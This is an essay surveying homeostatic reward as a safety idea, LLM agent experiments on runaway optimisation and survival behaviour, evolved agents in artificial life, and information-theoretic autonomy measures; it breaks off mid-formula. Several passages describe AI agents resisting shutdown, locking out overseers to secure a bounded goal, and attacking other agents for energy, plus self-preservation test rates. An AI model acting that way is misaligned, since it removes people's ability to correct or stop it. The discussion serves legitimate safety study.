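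The value of a meal also depends on thirst. At (4, 2) a meal is worth only 1.46, while a drink that adds 3 to the second variable is worth 2.19, so the agent does better by attending first to whichever variable is further off. Whether thirst affects a meal's value depends on how distance is measured. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025), which uses the idea to regulate how fast an agent learns, takes half the squared distance instead. With that formula, a meal at a nutrition level of 4 is worth 13.5 however thirsty the agent is, though at (4, 2) a drink is still worth more, at 19.5.

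The intermediate distances cancel in the sum of rewards over a run, so the total reward is the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. An agent that starts at (4, 8) can therefore never collect more than about 6.32, no matter how long it runs or how much food it controls. If it counts later rewards in full, it also gains nothing by starving itself to be rewarded for eating again.

The agent still maximises expected utility, however. It chooses actions for the highest expected total reward, but its utility function *U* now has a peak. Homeostatic reinforcement learning is therefore an alternative only to maximising something that grows without limit.

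### The safety case

The usual example of a limitless objective is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. In the version in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), the AI soon realises that it would be better off without humans, because they might switch it off. It also never has a reason to stop, because any leftover matter could become more paper clips.

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues in *Why Modelling Multi-objective Homeostasis Is Essential for AI Alignment* that bounded goals remove much of this incentive, because an agent that has reached its optimal zone gains nothing by going further. He stresses that excess should count as harm to the objective itself, not only as a side effect on other objectives. This is stricter than asking an agent to stop trying once it has done well enough, because the agent must also correct an excess it didn't cause.

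Pihlakas also argues for having several objectives at once. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* notes that the traditional way to combine objectives is to add them up with fixed weights. Suppose an agent can harvest ten units per step, divided between *A* and *B*, and its score is *A* + *B*. Taking ten of *A* and none of *B* then scores the same as taking five of each. If the score is √*A* + √*B*, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before, the even split scores 4.47 and the lopsided one 3.16. Pihlakas recommends such diminishing returns for things with no natural ceiling, like money, and set points for needs that have one.

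This part of the argument seems right. If someone can state what they want as a range, giving an AI that range is better than telling it to get as much as possible. But this only addresses which goals to specify, and a trained system doesn't necessarily pursue the goal its designers specified.

### Tests on language models

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) had an agent move around a grid in eight main test environments built around these themes. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid and tested language models on the numbers alone. At each step, the model received the current levels and a reward for its last action, and replied with the amounts to consume. The reward fell when a homeostatic variable exceeded its target.

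They tested two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten trials of 100 steps for each task:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep one variable near its target despite random changes | Both models largely succeeded |
| Keep two independent variables near their targets | Both often overshot one target without limit |
| Divide a fixed harvest between two goals with diminishing returns | Both often dropped one goal; an explicit hint to balance helped |
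| Harvest a resource that regrows | One model took too little, the other too much, though without exhausting it |

In one trial with two variables, the second variable was already about 300 units above its target when GPT-4o mini's requests for it started to escalate. The requests rose from 15 units to 20, then 25, and after a few interruptions reached 325 at step 99. The second variable ended the trial 10,978 units above target, while the first was 3 units off. In a trial of the harvesting task, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split between the two goals, gave everything to the first from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154.

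These examples of failures don't establish a failure rate. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published no total scores, although the raw data are available, and some trials went well to the end. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post they wrote with Datta Gupta, explains that averages hide the pattern because failures start at different steps and a trial that runs away with *A* cancels one that runs away with *B*. This is a good reason to publish individual runs, but one could still count how many of the ten trials failed. The research was also largely the work of a nine-day hackathon and used two small models from 2024, so it provides little evidence of how often current models fail.

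Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on unlimited maximisation when confused, or that they may be imitating their own recent replies. The evidence seems to favour imitation. A system that continues patterns in text would be expected to produce the sequence 15, 20, 25, and some runs got stuck in patterns that maximised nothing. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied only with 0 and 7 for part of one trial, and one of the models repeatedly harvested too little of a plentiful resource. A later abstract for *BioBlue* also puts more weight on imitation, but it does not explain why the runaway behaviour appears only when there are several objectives.

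A more general explanation is that models of that period became unreliable in any long task. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business, and every model sometimes misread its situation and went into loops from which it rarely recovered. As in BioBlue, this didn't depend on the model's memory being full. Pihlakas and Kuriakose reply that their models failed in specific ways that resembled runaway optimisation. A task in which continuing the obvious pattern meant taking less and less would help to separate these explanations, because a bias towards maximising would push the model away from that pattern.

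Larger models showed more restraint in a related setting. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), groups of identical agents shared a simulated fishery. GPT-4o mini and several other models typically took more than 70% of the fish in the first month and destroyed the stock within two. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 took less than half at first and kept the fishery going for the full twelve months. At least some of the failures therefore come from limited ability, so a more capable model may not share them.

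### Unlimited effort for a limited goal

A capable agent that accurately pursued a bounded goal could still be dangerous. Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for this in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his example, an AI has to make exactly one million paper clips. Once it has made them, it can't be certain it counted correctly, so it has a reason to count again, build better instruments, and eventually turn a great deal of matter into machinery for checking.

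An agent that only has to keep a greenhouse within a temperature range can still benefit from taking control of its surroundings. Suppose its utility is 1 if the temperature stays between 18 and 22 degrees all year and 0 otherwise, so that its expected utility is the probability of success. If locking the gardener out raises that probability from 0.99 to 0.999, the agent gains 0.009, and its utility function counts no loss against that gain. Taking over the local power supply might then add another 0.0009. The gains get smaller but never reach zero. A set point alone doesn't prevent this, because random disturbances keep pushing the temperature away from it, and the agent always benefits from removing their sources.

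Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 that a satisficer, an agent that accepts anything good enough instead of looking for the best, could easily become a maximiser. If it accepts any plan whose expected utility exceeds some threshold, then one acceptable plan is to build a maximiser or turn itself into one. The satisficer might choose a different plan, but its decision rule doesn't exclude this one.

In the comments on his post, Pihlakas answered a version of this problem that involves sub-agents. He disputed the assumption that building a powerful sub-agent has no downside, and opposed giving any powerful agent a single objective. He also said the agent would be responsible for whatever its sub-agent did. He presents homeostasis as only one of several properties that a safe system needs.

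The greenhouse agent would behave better with several objectives. If its electricity use also had a target, taking over the power supply would push that variable far out of range. But a target for electricity would not protect the gardener. Each bounded objective protects only what it measures, so the designer still has to think of everything an agent might sacrifice for a little more certainty, which was a large part of the difficulty with the paper clips.

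### Agents with a stake in surviving

The greenhouse agent gives no special priority to its own condition. Some proposals would make that condition one of the things an agent has to protect. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) proposes tests in which a model has simulated energy and temperature and has to rest or look for food even when that interferes with its assigned task. A model would score well by balancing its internal stability against the task. The paper argues that this approach could lead to safer AI, because systems with internal states of their own may be less indifferent to the internal states of other people.

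*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) goes further and removes the reward function. Programs would evolve in a designed environment, with no human-specified objective to exploit and no evaluator to deceive. The paper acknowledges that people could no longer specify behaviour directly, but describes this as a good exchange if they design the environment carefully enough. The proposal depends heavily on that condition, because programs that found a flaw in the environment's rules could still benefit from it.

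The obvious objection to making survival an agent's norm is that this gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. A paper clip maximiser also has a reason to resist, since it makes no paper clips while it is off, but that reason depends on its task and disappears if switching it off would produce more paper clips. An agent that values survival for its own sake has a reason to keep running even when its work is finished.

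Homeostatic reward doesn't automatically have this effect. By the formula above, an agent at its set point can't gain any net reward, because it loses at least as much from each disturbance as it can regain by recovering. If shutdown means only that rewards stop, such an agent has nothing to gain by staying on. An agent at (4, 8) can still gain up to 6.32, so it has a reason to stay on until it has eaten and drunk. If the designer instead scores shutdown as zero energy, far from the set point, this can give the agent a strong motive to resist.

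### Survival behaviour in a simulated ecology

Language models may also act to preserve themselves even when nobody has given them survival as a goal. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested this in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. The language model agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, where they used 2 units of energy to move or 1 to stay put, and gained 50 from a food source. An agent that ran out of energy died. Agents could also send messages, share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

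In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In another, the instructions told an agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The way there was either safe or crossed poison that would soon kill the agent. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each thing happened:

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Followed instructions, safe path | Followed instructions, poison |
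|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83.3 |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives language models survival-oriented habits of reasoning, since people who write about decisions constantly assume that survival is a goal. Some agents explained their actions in those terms. One apologised to its neighbour, said it needed energy to survive, and then announced an attack.

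The numbers give weaker support to the idea of an instinct. The paper doesn't state how many trials each percentage is based on, but the percentages are all multiples of one sixth and the reported spreads fit six trials, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" probably reduced this to one of six. If the sentence had no effect, a gap that large would still appear about 8% of the time.

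If a single instinct caused both behaviours, the models that attacked should also be the ones that avoided the poison, but only GPT-4o clearly did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always walked into the poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually gave its energy away, yet it followed the instruction to cross the poison in only a third of trials.

Turning back from the poison isn't clear evidence of self-preservation, because the agent might have judged that it would die before it could fetch the treasure. The three models that always complied got only about 7 squares north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path.

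The prompt didn't tell the agents to survive, but it wasn't neutral. It told them that they would die without energy and that they could "attack and kill" others to get it, listed their age as "steps survived", and asked about their feelings at every step. Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour when they removed the word "kill". They took the effect of the game sentence on GPT-4o as a sign that its aggression reflected a genuine instinct, which relaxed once the danger wasn't real. The effect could equally mean that the model was playing whatever role the text suggested, and that the sentence changed its role from a starving creature to a player in a game. The behaviour could be dangerous either way, though the role-playing explanation suggests that it will vary a lot with the setting.

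Self-preservation in LLM agents seems to vary. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports 18 runs in which agents had no task, and none tried to persist beyond its session. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4, which never attacked and never avoided the poison, had a self-preservation rate of 0.82 in tests that Anthropic designed to elicit it. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.85 on the same tests, but the later Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 0.10, so learning from human text does not make a high rate inevitable.

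Masumori and Ikegami also suggest that alignment could come from ecological pressure, if agents that respected society's values gained more resources and lasted longer. This could work while people control the resources. An agent that could obtain its own would no longer need anyone's approval, and the same pressure would then favour agents that escaped control.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea outside simulation. It gave language-model agents long-term memory, internet access and a budget that every computation reduced, and it counted running out of money as death. It also removed some default instructions that discouraged self-preservation. Paying for their own computing brings these agents closer to the 2009 definition, but the limit is still extrinsic, because the researchers decided that an agent dies when its budget runs out. People also set up accounts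 for the agents and repaired failures. The paper describes the project as a proof of concept and doesn't claim to have created artificial life.

### Whether machines that don't care can be a threat

Inman Harvey, who helped found evolutionary robotics, thinks worries about robots taking over rest on a confusion about motives. Harvey (2024) distinguishes two traditions in AI. One treats intelligence as computation, and the other, which includes artificial life, grew out of cybernetics. In his view, the cybernetic tradition made deep learning possible, but AI researchers have nearly always followed the computational tradition and framed their problems as building tools for people. He concludes that because tools have no agency or motivations of their own ("the robots could not care less"), any risk is the fault of the humans who use them.

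The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden had similarly claimed in a lecture that robots won't take over because they don't care. Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018) agreed that no computer of the time had anything like human motives but found no convincing explanation of why computers could never have them. One possible explanation, suggested by the work on viability, is that an organism cares because it can die, and a program with a backup can't die in the same way. But that wouldn't prevent somebody from building a system that can die in that way.

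Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, accepts a similar picture of today's systems but draws the opposite conclusion about risk. He argues that the more plausible and nearer danger is that digital systems will develop the kind of agency organisms have, whether or not they are highly intelligent. Harvey could reply that people would have to create such systems deliberately. OpenLife supports both positions, because it shows that people will try to create them and that doing so currently takes a good deal of human help.

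Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that people who want general intelligence will have to accept agents with drives like an animal's, rooted ultimately in self-preservation. He holds that a robot nurse or waiter, for example, would need such drives to set its own subgoals and cope with situations nobody foresaw, but that an agent with these drives could also deceive and disobey. He thinks the best people can hope for is an agent whose behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, the standard we apply to well-behaved people and trained animals.

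If Minai is right, Harvey's reassurance applies only to machines of limited use. But Minai defines general intelligence as the ability to exploit an environment on the agent's own behalf, which partly assumes self-interest from the start. A system could do most of the work people want without meeting that definition. The language-model agents that crossed the poison every time could plan and act without evident concern for themselves, at least in that setting.

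The harder objection for Harvey is that a machine can do harm without caring about anything. The greenhouse agent locks the gardener out because the lock makes a draught less likely, and for the same reason it would resist an engineer who came to switch it off. Harvey could accept this and still hold the people who chose the agent's goal and installed it responsible. His argument would then be about who is to blame, and it would not show that the gardener will be able to get in.

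## Evolved agents and what was found inside them

To predict whether the greenhouse agent would lock the gardener out, someone could try to find its goal inside it. If the agent is literally an expected utility maximiser, it stores its probabilities in one place and its utilities in another, and a separate procedure searches for the best plan. An engineer could then read the utilities, or replace them without changing anything else. But a system might behave as if it had beliefs, goals and plans without having a separate part for any of them. Artificial life researchers have looked for such parts in evolved agents, where no designer decided in advance whether to include them.

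### Evolving a controller and taking it apart

The researcher specifies a simulated body, its sensors and a task, evolves a small neural network to control the body, and then analyses the best network as completely as possible. Bedau notes that evolving the controller also spares the researcher from designing one by hand, which would mean getting many interconnected parts to work together.

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, Beer (2003) compares evolved agents to the frictionless planes of early physics. Nobody could measure an animal's nervous system, body and surroundings all at once, but researchers can measure every quantity in a simulation.

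Beer's controllers are continuous-time recurrent neural networks. "Recurrent" means that the connections can form loops, so a neuron's activity can affect the same neuron later. The state *s*<sub>*i*</sub> of each neuron changes according to

τ<sub>*i*</sub> d*s*<sub>*i*</sub>/d*t* = −*s*<sub>*i*</sub> + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*ji*</sub> σ(*g*<sub>*j*</sub>(*s*<sub>*j*</sub> + θ<sub>*j*</sub>)) + *I*<sub>*i*</sub>.

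- The term −*s*<sub>*i*</sub> makes the state decay towards zero when nothing else acts on it.
- The weight *w*<sub>*ji*</sub> is the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. A positive weight excites and a negative one inhibits.
- The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns a neuron's state into an output between 0 and 1. The bias θ<sub>*j*</sub> determines how easily neuron *j* becomes active, and the gain *g*<sub>*j*</sub> determines how sharply its output rises.
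- The input *I*<sub>*i*</sub> comes from outside the network, for example from a sensor.
- The time constant τ<sub>*i*</sub> determines how slowly the neuron responds.

Even one such neuron can store a memory. Suppose it has a connection to itself of strength 10, a bias of −5, a gain of 1 and no input. Its state can then rest near 0.07 or near 9.93. A brief input can move it from one value to the other, where it stays after the input ends.

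### An agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

The agent that Beer analysed in 2003 has a circular body that moves left and right while objects fall towards it, one at a time. It must catch circles and avoid diamonds. It senses objects with seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and each ray excites its own sensory neuron more strongly the closer the object is. In the agent's fourteen-neuron network, the seven sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which connect to one another and to two motor neurons that push the body in opposite directions.

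Evolution set the weights, biases, time constants and gain. Each candidate faced 24 falling objects, and its score depended only on how close it was to each object at the end of the fall. Beer ran fourteen experiments with small variations, and seven produced an average score above 90%. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 test objects and 97.08% on 10,000 objects that fell from random positions.

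This agent first centres the object in its view, then moves back and forth beneath it. The swings get smaller until the agent stops beneath the object if it is a circle, but the agent makes a large movement away if it is a diamond. The agent's seven rays give a very coarse picture, and Beer thinks the scanning probably exaggerates the small differences between the two shapes.

He then tested the agent with altered shapes, as a psychologist might test an animal. The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the shapes differ only at the diamond's corners. The agent was responding mainly to width. Adding a left or right corner to the circle was enough to make the agent avoid it, while adding the corner facing the agent made very little difference.

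To find out when the agent decides, Beer swapped one shape for the other at different moments during the fall and checked whether the swap changed the outcome. He found no single moment of decision, because the agent's commitment came and went. With a circle, it was uncommitted while centring the object, largely committed to a catch during the first scan, and uncommitted again during later scans except when it changed direction. The outcome became stable only when the agent had nearly finished catching or avoiding the object.

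When an object was held still at close range, the agent centred itself under a diamond and moved away from a circle, the opposite of what it does when they fall. It would not normally face this situation, because by the time a falling object is that close, the agent has already centred itself under the circle or moved away from the diamond. Beer concludes that the distinction between circles and diamonds arises over time, as the network, the body and the falling object affect one another, and is not something the network "knows".

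### How the circle stops the agent

Beer's explanation starts from the velocity the agent would eventually settle into if an object stayed at a given position. Across much of the agent's view, that velocity would bring the object back towards the centre. But the neurons take time to respond, and this lag makes the agent overshoot, which produces the scanning.

When an object is in one central region, it activates so many rays that the inhibition of the interneurons outweighs their excitation, and the network settles on no sideways movement. After the agent's last scan, a circle enters this region when the network no longer has enough lag to carry the agent past it, so the agent stops. In the adjacent regions, the agent moves away from the object. These regions are larger for a diamond because it is wider, so the agent moves away before it can come to rest.

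The explanation also correctly predicted that the agent would start catching some diamonds again at two widths greater than the normal 42 units, which happened from about 48 units and from about 59. It correctly predicted, too, that disabling the connection between two particular interneurons just as a circle entered the central region would make the agent avoid the circle.

This account contains no goal that an engineer could read. The preference for circles was in the fitness function, which isn't part of the agent. There is also no obvious small change that would make the agent catch diamonds instead. Swapping the two motor neurons, for instance, would probably make it flee from everything, because both behaviours begin with centring the object.

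### The argument against representation

Cognitive science has traditionally explained such behaviour by internal representations, states inside the agent that stand in for things outside it. Beer argues that this agent doesn't seem to need them. His argument has roughly five premises:

1. Representations are supposed to explain how an agent's behaviour can depend on more than its current sensory input.
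2. Internal state is enough to explain that. Any system whose state changes slowly enough can respond to the same input in different ways, depending on its past.
3. Not every internal state is a representation. A representation has to be an identifiable state whose role is to carry particular information.
4. The analysis found no such states. There were no detectors for circles or corners, no evidence that any combination of interneurons stood for width, and no clear neural event that matched the decision.
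5. The dynamics explain what the agent does, and even predict new behaviour, without mentioning representations.

The second premise is hard to deny. The third depends partly on the meaning of "representation", and Beer admits that the word is too malleable for any example to disprove the general hypothesis. He worries that if it comes to mean any internal state that correlates with something outside, the claim that minds work by representation will no longer mean much.

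Premise 4 is weaker, because failing to find a representation of width doesn't show that there isn't one. The agent responds to width, and a code spread over several neurons and moments would be easy to miss.

Wheeler, in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, draws a much more general conclusion from work on agents of this kind, arguing that cognition should be understood as the way the states of certain dynamical systems evolve rather than as computation. One agent with fourteen neurons can't support such a broad conclusion, but it can challenge the claim that a particular behaviour always requires representations. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, defend Beer's method on similar grounds. They argue that when a very simple system does something people expected to require representations, it can correct misconceptions about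 what underlies the behaviour, whether or not the system is itself cognitive.

The main objection is that the task is too easy. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio call a problem "representation-hungry" if solving it seems to require something inside the agent to stand in for what its senses can't supply, such as an absent object. The falling circle in Beer's task is in plain view. Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, praised Beer's analysis as a "tour de force" but noted that behaviours like this one had seemed good candidates for more traditional explanations. Beer grants that the objection has some truth, but replies that even here the object alone doesn't determine the behaviour, and that he and his colleagues were already extending the method to tasks involving short-term memory and selective attention.

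Designing a task that an agent can't solve by moving cleverly is harder than it looks. In *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues discuss a finding that agents with no internal state can sometimes cope when identical sensor readings require different responses. An agent can, for example, move until the readings differ.

### Measuring what a network represents

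In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) adapted van Dartel's task so that it required memory. A block two or four units wide falls diagonally across a 20-by-20 grid, and the agent has to catch the small blocks and avoid the large ones. Its four sensors have a blind spot in the middle, so most readings fit either size. The agent also has to work out which way the block is moving, which requires readings from at least two moments.

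They defined representation as

*R* = *H*(*E* : *M* | *S*),

the information, in bits, that the agent's internal states *M* share with the state of the environment *E*, beyond what the sensors *S* already show. For example, suppose the current readings leave it completely uncertain whether the block is moving left or right. A node that has stored the direction then has an *R* of 1 bit. A node that only copies the current readings has an *R* of 0, and so does a camera.

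Marstaller and colleagues evolved two kinds of network: neural networks and networks of logic gates, which they call Markov brains. Each network had four sensor nodes, ten internal nodes and two motor nodes. They ran 200 populations of each kind for 10,000 generations and tested every candidate on all 80 possible starting conditions.

On average, *R* rose with fitness in both kinds of network. Eighteen of the Markov brain runs reached a perfect score, while the best neural networks got 77 of 80 right. Among the final Markov brains, those with higher *R* also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. Among the neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, not significantly different from zero. In an earlier experiment with neural networks of fixed layout, fitness had increased while *R* stayed roughly constant.

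Marstaller and colleagues take their results to support the view that representations are key to complex behaviour, and suggest that *R* should predict an agent's long-term success. The Markov brains fit this prediction well, but the neural networks don't, at least in comparisons between runs. The proposed explanation, that neural networks form memories less easily, is speculative.

*R* is also limited as a measure because it depends on which facts about the environment the researchers include. Here they chose four: whether any sensor was active, which side the block was on, its size and its direction. *R* measures only correlation, so a node could hold information that nothing else in the network uses. A high *R* therefore doesn't meet Beer's standard for a representation.

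Even when an evolved agent has a representation, inspecting the agent may not reveal it. Information about a single feature was usually spread over several nodes, and some combinations of nodes can hold more of it than the same nodes hold separately. Marstaller and colleagues reduced one perfect Markov brain to eight logical formulas, but still warn that evolution produces designs nobody understands at a fundamental level.

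The two studies are less opposed than they seem. The interneurons in Beer's agent always lag slightly behind its sensors, so they probably carry some information about the object that the current sensor readings lack. If so, *R* would be above zero. Beer claims that this activity doesn't also stand in for the object's width.

In 2015, Beer and Paul Williams applied both informational and dynamical analysis to a single evolved agent. The agent had to compare two objects that fell one after the other, and catch the second only if it was smaller than the first. The first object was gone by the time the agent acted, so this task is much closer to what Clark and Toribio had in mind. The informational analysis traced how information about the objects moved through the agent and combined into a decision. The dynamical analysis described the same decision by the shape and timing of the agent's paths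 through its state space.

In the talk abstract *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer describes the two theories as mathematical lenses for examining any system and says the question shouldn't be which is right. This undermines the fifth premise of the earlier argument. If both descriptions can be true of the same agent, a successful dynamical explanation doesn't show that the agent lacks representations, nor does tracing information through the agent show that it has them.

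### Agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure

Alignment researchers ask a more general version of this question. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, meaning roughly a model of the world, a goal and a process that uses the model to choose actions. The obvious counterexample is an enormous table that lists an action for every possible history of observations. The table behaves exactly like the agent it copies, but it only looks up each action.

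Such a table is usually far too big to exist. With four on/off sensors and twenty time steps, there are 2<sup>80</sup> possible histories, about 10<sup>24</sup>. Alex Altair, who has tried to formalise the question, therefore considers only policies that are short as well as successful across a wide range of environments.

The evolved agents don't test this restricted version very well. One of the deterministic Markov brains is tested from only 80 starting conditions, for twenty steps each, so a table with at most 1,600 entries would reproduce all its behaviour in those tests. In a task that small, there is little selection pressure for a compact, general solution, which is where one would most expect to find a world model.

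John Wentworth proposed in 2021 that researchers look for "selection theorems", results showing that a given kind of selection in a given kind of environment favours agents with a certain internal structure. A forerunner is the good regulator theorem, which Ashby published with Roger Conant in 1970. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The proof establishes something weaker, roughly that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system, a standard by which a thermostat counts as a model of the room.

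In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a more substantial result about agents that can pursue many different goals, including ones made up of many steps, in an environment they can fully observe. If such an agent achieves these goals nearly as reliably as the best possible agent, its choices alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate model of how the environment works.

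To see why, suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We have the agent press the button 100 times, with a goal it can meet in either of two ways: the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. The agent has to commit to one at the start, and a competent agent chooses the more likely one. By repeating this with different values of *k* and seeing where its choice changes, we can estimate the probability that the door opens.

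This is good evidence that a sufficiently general agent must contain information about its world. But the theorem allows that information to be spread through the network as widely as the discrimination is in Beer's agent, rather than held in a separate part. In the theorem, the goals also come from outside the agent, so it doesn't establish that an agent has a goal stored inside it. And it doesn't apply to agents with a single fixed task, including all the evolved agents described here.

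Accurate prediction alone seems to require less. Also in 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to output the forces on the planets, the results didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. The network had apparently learned rules that worked for its task without learning the simple law that produced the data.

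### From fourteen neurons to billions of connections

With five interneurons and one fixed task, these evolved networks have little room for a general model of the world and little use for one. A large network trained on thousands of tasks has the room, and it would often benefit from reusing one model for many goals. But it also has room for many special-purpose rules, and results from the small networks don't show whether a general model or such rules will dominate.

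Evolved agents can refute universal claims. Beer's agent shows that a system can sort objects and act on the result without any one part that does the sorting, and this holds however large other systems are. It doesn't show how common this is. Beer analysed only the best agent, and he says that nobody had yet checked whether his findings hold for others evolved on the same task. The comparison between Markov brains and neural networks also suggests that an agent's structure depends on what it is built from, so a selection theorem that considers only the task and the selection pressure could miss much of what determines that structure.

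Beer's experiments also give some warnings about method. Removing one interneuron barely changed the agent's success with diamonds (99.38% to 99.18%) but reduced its success with circles from 95.08% to 88.77%, because the neuron had a small but crucial effect at one point in the behaviour. A researcher who tested only diamonds would have concluded that the neuron did nothing. The experiment with stationary objects is more worrying, because the agent's response was the reverse of its normal one. Someone who identified a "circle-avoiding" state from that experiment would have been wrong about what the agent does with falling circles.

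Researchers who look for goals inside a language model could make both mistakes. They can remove parts of the network or change its internal activity and see what happens, as Beer did, but they can't yet check their interpretation against a complete account of how the network works.

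## Autonomy and empowerment as measurable quantities

Beer needed a long analysis to explain one agent with fourteen neurons. If a program could calculate autonomy as a number, researchers could compare hundreds of agents without analyzing each one by hand. Artificial life researchers long lacked such a number, although they used the word "autonomy" constantly. Boden (2008), in *Autonomy*, called it a buzzword that people generally regarded as a good thing, and complained that its spread and popularity had not made it clearer.

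### Predicting a system from its own state

The same journal issue contained a proposal for measuring autonomy, which Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in a paper also called *Autonomy*, described as tentative. It uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *S*<sub>*n*</sub> be the system's state at step *n*, and let *E*<sub>*n*</sub> be the state of its environment. The measure is

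*A*<sub>*m*</sub> = *I*(*S*<sub>*n*+1</sub> ; *S*<sub>*n*</sub> | *E*<sub>*n*</sub>, …, *E*<sub>*n*−*m*</sub>).

This is how much the system's present state tells us about its next state when we already know the environment's present state and its previous *m* states. It equals the difference between two amounts of uncertainty:

*H*(*S*<sub>*n*+1</sub> | *E*<sub>*n*</sub>, …, *E*<sub>*n*−*m*</sub>) − *H*(*S*<sub>*n*+1</sub> | *S*<sub>*n*</sub>, *E*<sub>*n*</sub>, …, *E*<sub>*n*−*m*</sub>).

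The first amount is zero if the environment determines what the system does next. Subtracting the second removes randomness, since a system that behaves randomly isn't determining its own behaviour either.

The measure goes wrong when the system controls its environment. Suppose a blinking lamp lights up a wall, and we treat the wall as the lamp's environment. The wall shows whether the lamp is on, so the lamp's own state adds nothing and *A*<sub>0</sub> is zero, even though the lamp is entirely in control. For such cases, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment and using

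*A*\* = *I*(*S*<sub>*n*+1</sub> ; *S*<sub>*n*</sub>).

The table applies both formulas to five lamps. Except in the fourth row, the environment is a coin that somebody flips at every step. The observer doesn't know whether the lamp started on or off.

| What the lamp does | *A*<sub>0</sub> (bits) | *A*\* (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the coin | 0 | 0 |
| Goes on or off at random | 0 | 0 |
| Alternates between on and off | 1 | 1 |
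| Alternates, with the lit wall as its environment | 0 | 1 |
| Changes on tails, stays as it is on heads | 1 | 0 |

Most agents affect their surroundings and are affected by them, so observation alone can't determine which side caused a correlation. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore define a causal version of the measure for systems whose causal structure is known. Even this version can't determine how much the lamp and the coin each contribute to the last lamp's next state, because that state depends on both jointly.

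Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, separate the autonomy measures *A*<sub>0</sub> and *A*\* into parts. Both measures include the information that only the system's state provides. *A*<sub>0</sub> adds the information that requires the system's and environment's states together, while *A*\* adds the information that either state would provide alone. They tracked these parts in agents learning by reward, such as one that collected food on a five-by-five grid. Some of the parts correlated strongly with an agent's reward and with its behaviour when its observations were disturbed.

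The alternating lamp gets the highest score possible for anything with two states, so a high score isn't enough for agency. The measure also needs someone to specify what counts as the system. Bertschinger and colleagues applied it to systems including gliders and the 1974 model of self-production, and concluded that the division between system and environment, which they had taken for granted, was only "seemingly innocent". One reason, from Biehl's argument about gliders, is that no fixed rule can pick out a particular moving glider from a snapshot of the grid.

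Another difficulty is memory. A device that only stores the last three coin flips has an *A*<sub>0</sub> of 2 bits, an *A*<sub>1</sub> of 1 bit and an *A*<sub>2</sub> of zero, because an observer who has seen enough flips already knows what the device has stored. Bertschinger (2009) reported a close relationship between autonomy and memory. It is hard to say whether memories should count towards autonomy, because a person who acts on childhood experience is also using information that came from outside.

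### Seth's version

The neuroscientist Anil Seth based his measure of autonomy on prediction errors, first in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (Seth, 2007) and then in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (Seth, 2010). In Granger causality, a concept from economics, one variable "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other's future beyond what the other's own past provides. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (Barrett, Barnett and Seth, 2010) gives the standard formula as the logarithm of the ratio between the error variances of two linear predictions, one made without the first variable's past and one made with it.

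Seth turned this around to ask how much a system's own past improves predictions of its future. In the same notation, his measure, G-autonomy, is

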